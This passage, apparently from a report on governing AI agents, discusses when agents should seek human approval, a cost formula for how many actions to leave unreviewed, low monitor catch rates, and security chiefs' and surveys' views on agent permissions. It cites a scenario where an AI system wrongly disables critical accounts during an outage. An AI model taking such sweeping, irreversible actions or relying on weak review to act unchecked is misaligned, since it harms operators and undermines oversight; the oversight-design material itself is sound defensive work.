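*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent acts freely within agreed limits, asks permission for actions at the edge of those limits, and stops or refers the matter to someone when an action falls outside them. The more severe the action, the more confident the agent must be that it is permitted. If asking a person costs $5 and a mistake would cost $500, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1%. If the mistake would cost $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. A model is unlikely to estimate its own reliability that precisely, so a fixed rule is safer for actions where a mistake would cost the most.

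People can't approve everything either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for how many of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed:

cost per action = r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Here, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly unreviewed mistakes lead to further ones. In the worked examples, when expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. When expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the unreviewed share falls to 8%, and when it exceeds the review cost, a person should review everything.

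The formula is only a conceptual model, and it assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, and ignoring β, a review is worthwhile only if the expected harm is more than seven times the review's cost. A company should therefore reserve human approval for a few important actions.

Whether an action needs a monitor also depends on how clearly someone can write the rule. In *AI Should Guide, Not Decide*, Davis, a security researcher at Cisco, sorts decisions by how well defined the task is and how serious a mistake would be. Davis would let ordinary automation hold suspicious payments, with audit logs and a way to reverse the decision, but would use AI only to advise people on matters such as responding to a security incident. In one of Davis's scenarios, an AI system mistakes urgent maintenance for an attack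 and disables critical accounts during an outage. An AI monitor could make the same mistake. Blocking one command is usually a small intervention, but a monitor that can disable accounts has wide reach, so a company should put that power in the bottom-right cell of the table.

### How this compares with what security chiefs say

Several security chiefs describe something close to the mixed policy. Michael Scott of Immuta, which sells data-access controls, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that an agent shouldn't automatically receive all its user's permissions. Immuta lets employees build agents but reviews each one before publication and again before it connects to anything new. Tim Rains of the home-security company ADT, in Okta's *ADT CISO Tim Rains on why AI agent access is crucial*, wants temporary access,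 human approval for riskier actions and a quick way to disable an agent. He also asks whether anyone can predict what privileges an agent will need, which is a difficulty for the mixed policy.

The security chief of a healthcare company told Deloitte that trying to prevent every compromise would make it very hard to do business, and that companies should aim to detect and contain compromises quickly. This is sensible when containment can still limit the damage, but not enough when a deletion takes seconds. Noam Vander of the software company Atera, quoted in SecurityBrief Asia, says that nobody should have to approve every action, but that someone should decide in advance which actions require approval.

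These interviews aren't a representative sample, and several of the companies sell related products. Surveys suggest that practice is less careful than the interviews imply. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls for AI. Only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes, and roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking. By the table above, this is acceptable only for changes that are easy to undo and affect very little. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio suggests that organisations postpone setting limits because they don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, and then rarely return to it.

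Many companies also haven't decided how much risk they will accept. In an Okta survey of 306 security executives, reported in SC Media's *Loss of control*, only 31% said they fully agreed with their senior management and board on acceptable levels of AI risk. In a December 2025 interview with Deloitte, the security chief of a Japanese financial group said that in many organisations nobody has clearly defined the appetite for cyber risk. A board can begin by naming the largest loss the company could survive. The security team can then list the permissions that could cause a larger loss and withhold them from agents, even without a reliable estimate of the base rate.
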